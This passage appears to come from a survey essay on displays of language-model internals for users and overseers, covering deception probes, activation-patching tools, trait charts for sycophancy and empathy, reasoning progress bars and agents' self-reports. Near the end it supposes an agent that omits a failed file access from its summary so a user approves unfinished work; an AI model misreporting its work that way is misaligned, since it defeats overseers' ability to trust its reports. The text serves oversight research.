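| Awareness of high stakes | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The score of 0.71 came from stories in which the model plays a character with a reason to lie. In earlier work, a probe on a model with about nine times as many parameters scored 0.96 on the same stories, so larger models may be easier to read. But a bar driven by either probe would move just as smoothly, so observers couldn't tell from its movement which probe was less accurate. Bajwa and Poesio built an interface that displays a probe's score for every token, but they didn't test it on users.

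*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser tool that lets non-experts run a causal test called *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run of a model into a run with a slightly different prompt to find out which layers affect the answer. A study of 61 non-experts was inconclusive on whether people learned more with PatchLens than with another teaching tool, though PatchLens users reported less mental demand. The tool helps people study how a model completes a given sentence, but a supervisor who must decide within seconds whether to stop an agent would need something quicker.

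### Watching a chatbot's character change

*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) and its successor tested displays of how a chatbot behaves rather than what it has inferred about its user. In the first paper, 80 people wrote instructions for an emotional-support chatbot. About half then saw a chart of the chatbot's predicted traits, such as empathy and sycophancy, computed from the model's activations.

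People rated the chart's helpfulness 5.98 out of 7, and those who saw it trusted their chatbot more than people who didn't see it (5.60 compared with 5.13). But they felt no better able to predict its unintended behaviour, revised their instructions no more often, and ended up with chatbots similar to the other group's. The extra trust is hard to justify. The chart displayed hallucination in the same way as the other traits, even though the hallucination readings only weakly followed the levels that the researchers had written into test instructions.

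The successor used a live display. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, divided 246 people into three groups. One saw a chart that changed during the conversation, another saw a chart based only on the chatbot's instructions, and the third saw no chart. For each of six traits, the software calculated

score = (a · v) / |v|²

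Here, a is the list of activations at the end of the user's message. The direction v is the difference between the average activations when the model shows the trait and when it shows the opposite. The software then rescaled the scores so people could compare the traits.

One part of the live display closely resembles Beggs and Tucker's moving point. A dot lies on a line between two opposites, such as "sycophantic" and "honest", and a trail connects it to its earlier positions. The dot moves once per message. Because the software calculates the score before the model starts to reply, the display could in principle warn a user about the reply's tone.

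After ten minutes of conversation, participants rated how the chatbot had behaved, and the researchers compared these ratings with the average scores. People with either chart came closer to those scores than people with none, by a modest 0.36 standard deviations. People with the live chart came closer than those with the fixed one, by 0.32. The benefit was mostly in conversations with a chatbot that would play any character, whose traits varied more. Only participants without a chart became more confident that they could predict the chatbot.

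This is the best evidence here that a live display of a network's state changes what people understand, but it has a serious weakness. The researchers judged accuracy by the same scores that the live chart displayed. Participants with a chart had to combine many readings into one judgement, so they couldn't just copy a number, but they had seen the scores behind the correct answer and the group without a chart had not. The test of "anticipation" asked people to predict the chatbot's initial scores, not a particular reply, and it was easier still because those with a chart could look at it while they made their predictions.

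It is also unclear whether the scores measured what people mean by these traits. One participant described the chatbot as "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest rating for empathy, although its empathy score was negative throughout. Karny and colleagues count this as the participant's mistake. They checked the scores against instructions and messages written to produce each trait, but not against independent ratings of the replies in these conversations. In the first session, when nobody had a chart, people's ratings were further from the scores after the chat than before it. Karny and colleagues argue that the text hid the model's true tendencies, but the scores may instead not have reflected something that readers could see.

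### A progress bar for reasoning

Many models write a long stretch of reasoning before they answer, and users would like to know when it will end. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, divided finished stretches of reasoning into ten equal parts and trained probes to recognise which part a token came from. To get a smooth bar, they multiply the midpoint of each part by its probability and add up the results. If a probe gives 20% to the fifth part, 50% to the sixth and 30% to the seventh, the bar shows

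0.2 × 45% + 0.5 × 55% + 0.3 × 65% = 56%

The best probe chose the right part 36% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On reasoning longer than any in its training data, it was right 21% of the time.

Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues also trained models to write progress percentages into their own reasoning. On mathematics problems, the best of these models was wrong by 16 percentage points on average. If its bar shows 50% after two minutes, the model needs almost four more minutes if the true figure is 34%, but only one if it is 66%. The bar can help an observer decide whether to do something else while waiting, but it is too rough for anyone who has to be ready at a particular moment.

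Much of the accuracy may come from counting tokens. If similar problems usually take 6,000 tokens, a model that has written 3,000 is probably about halfway. The best trained model did better than rules based on token counts on mathematics, but on logic puzzles and other tasks the rules often did as well or better. A progress bar that mostly counts tokens will look normal even when the model is stuck.

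The bar also tracks progress toward the end of the model's writing, which can come long after the model finds the answer. *DyCon* (2026) reports that the correct answer typically first appeared about 33% of the way through the reasoning in one model and 43% in another. Even if the bar were perfectly accurate, a user who wanted to interrupt once the model had found the answer, but waited for the bar to fill, would often wait more than twice as long as necessary. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues did not test whether their bar helps people decide when to wait or interrupt.

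### The agent's own account

The simplest display is a sentence in which the model describes its plan or progress. Such sentences are easy to read and can be specific, but the model generates them like any other text, and they may not match the process that produced its actions. Chen and colleagues rejected them as a basis for their dashboard because models often give convincing but spurious explanations. Written reasoning may also lag behind the model's internal state. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues cite research in which probes could sometimes read a model's final answer from its activations before it appeared in the written reasoning.

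An account can also mislead by leaving something out. Suppose an agent can't open a file it needs, finishes the rest of the task and doesn't mention the file in its summary. A user who read only the summary might approve unfinished work.

Users can't be expected to detect such faults from the text alone. Karny and colleagues cite research in which even unfaithful explanations raised people's trust. They also cite work in which trust depended more on whether people agreed with a model's answer than on how well it reasoned.

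The execution record provides a check on the model's summary, much as a flow sensor does for a valve. If the surrounding program logs every failed attempt to open a file, the display can put "file not found" next to the summary, whether or not the model mentions it. The log won't show that the agent has misunderstood the task, because every command may succeed while the agent edits the wrong document. If the display also shows the agent's plan, and the plan names the document to be edited, the user can catch that mistake before the editing starts.
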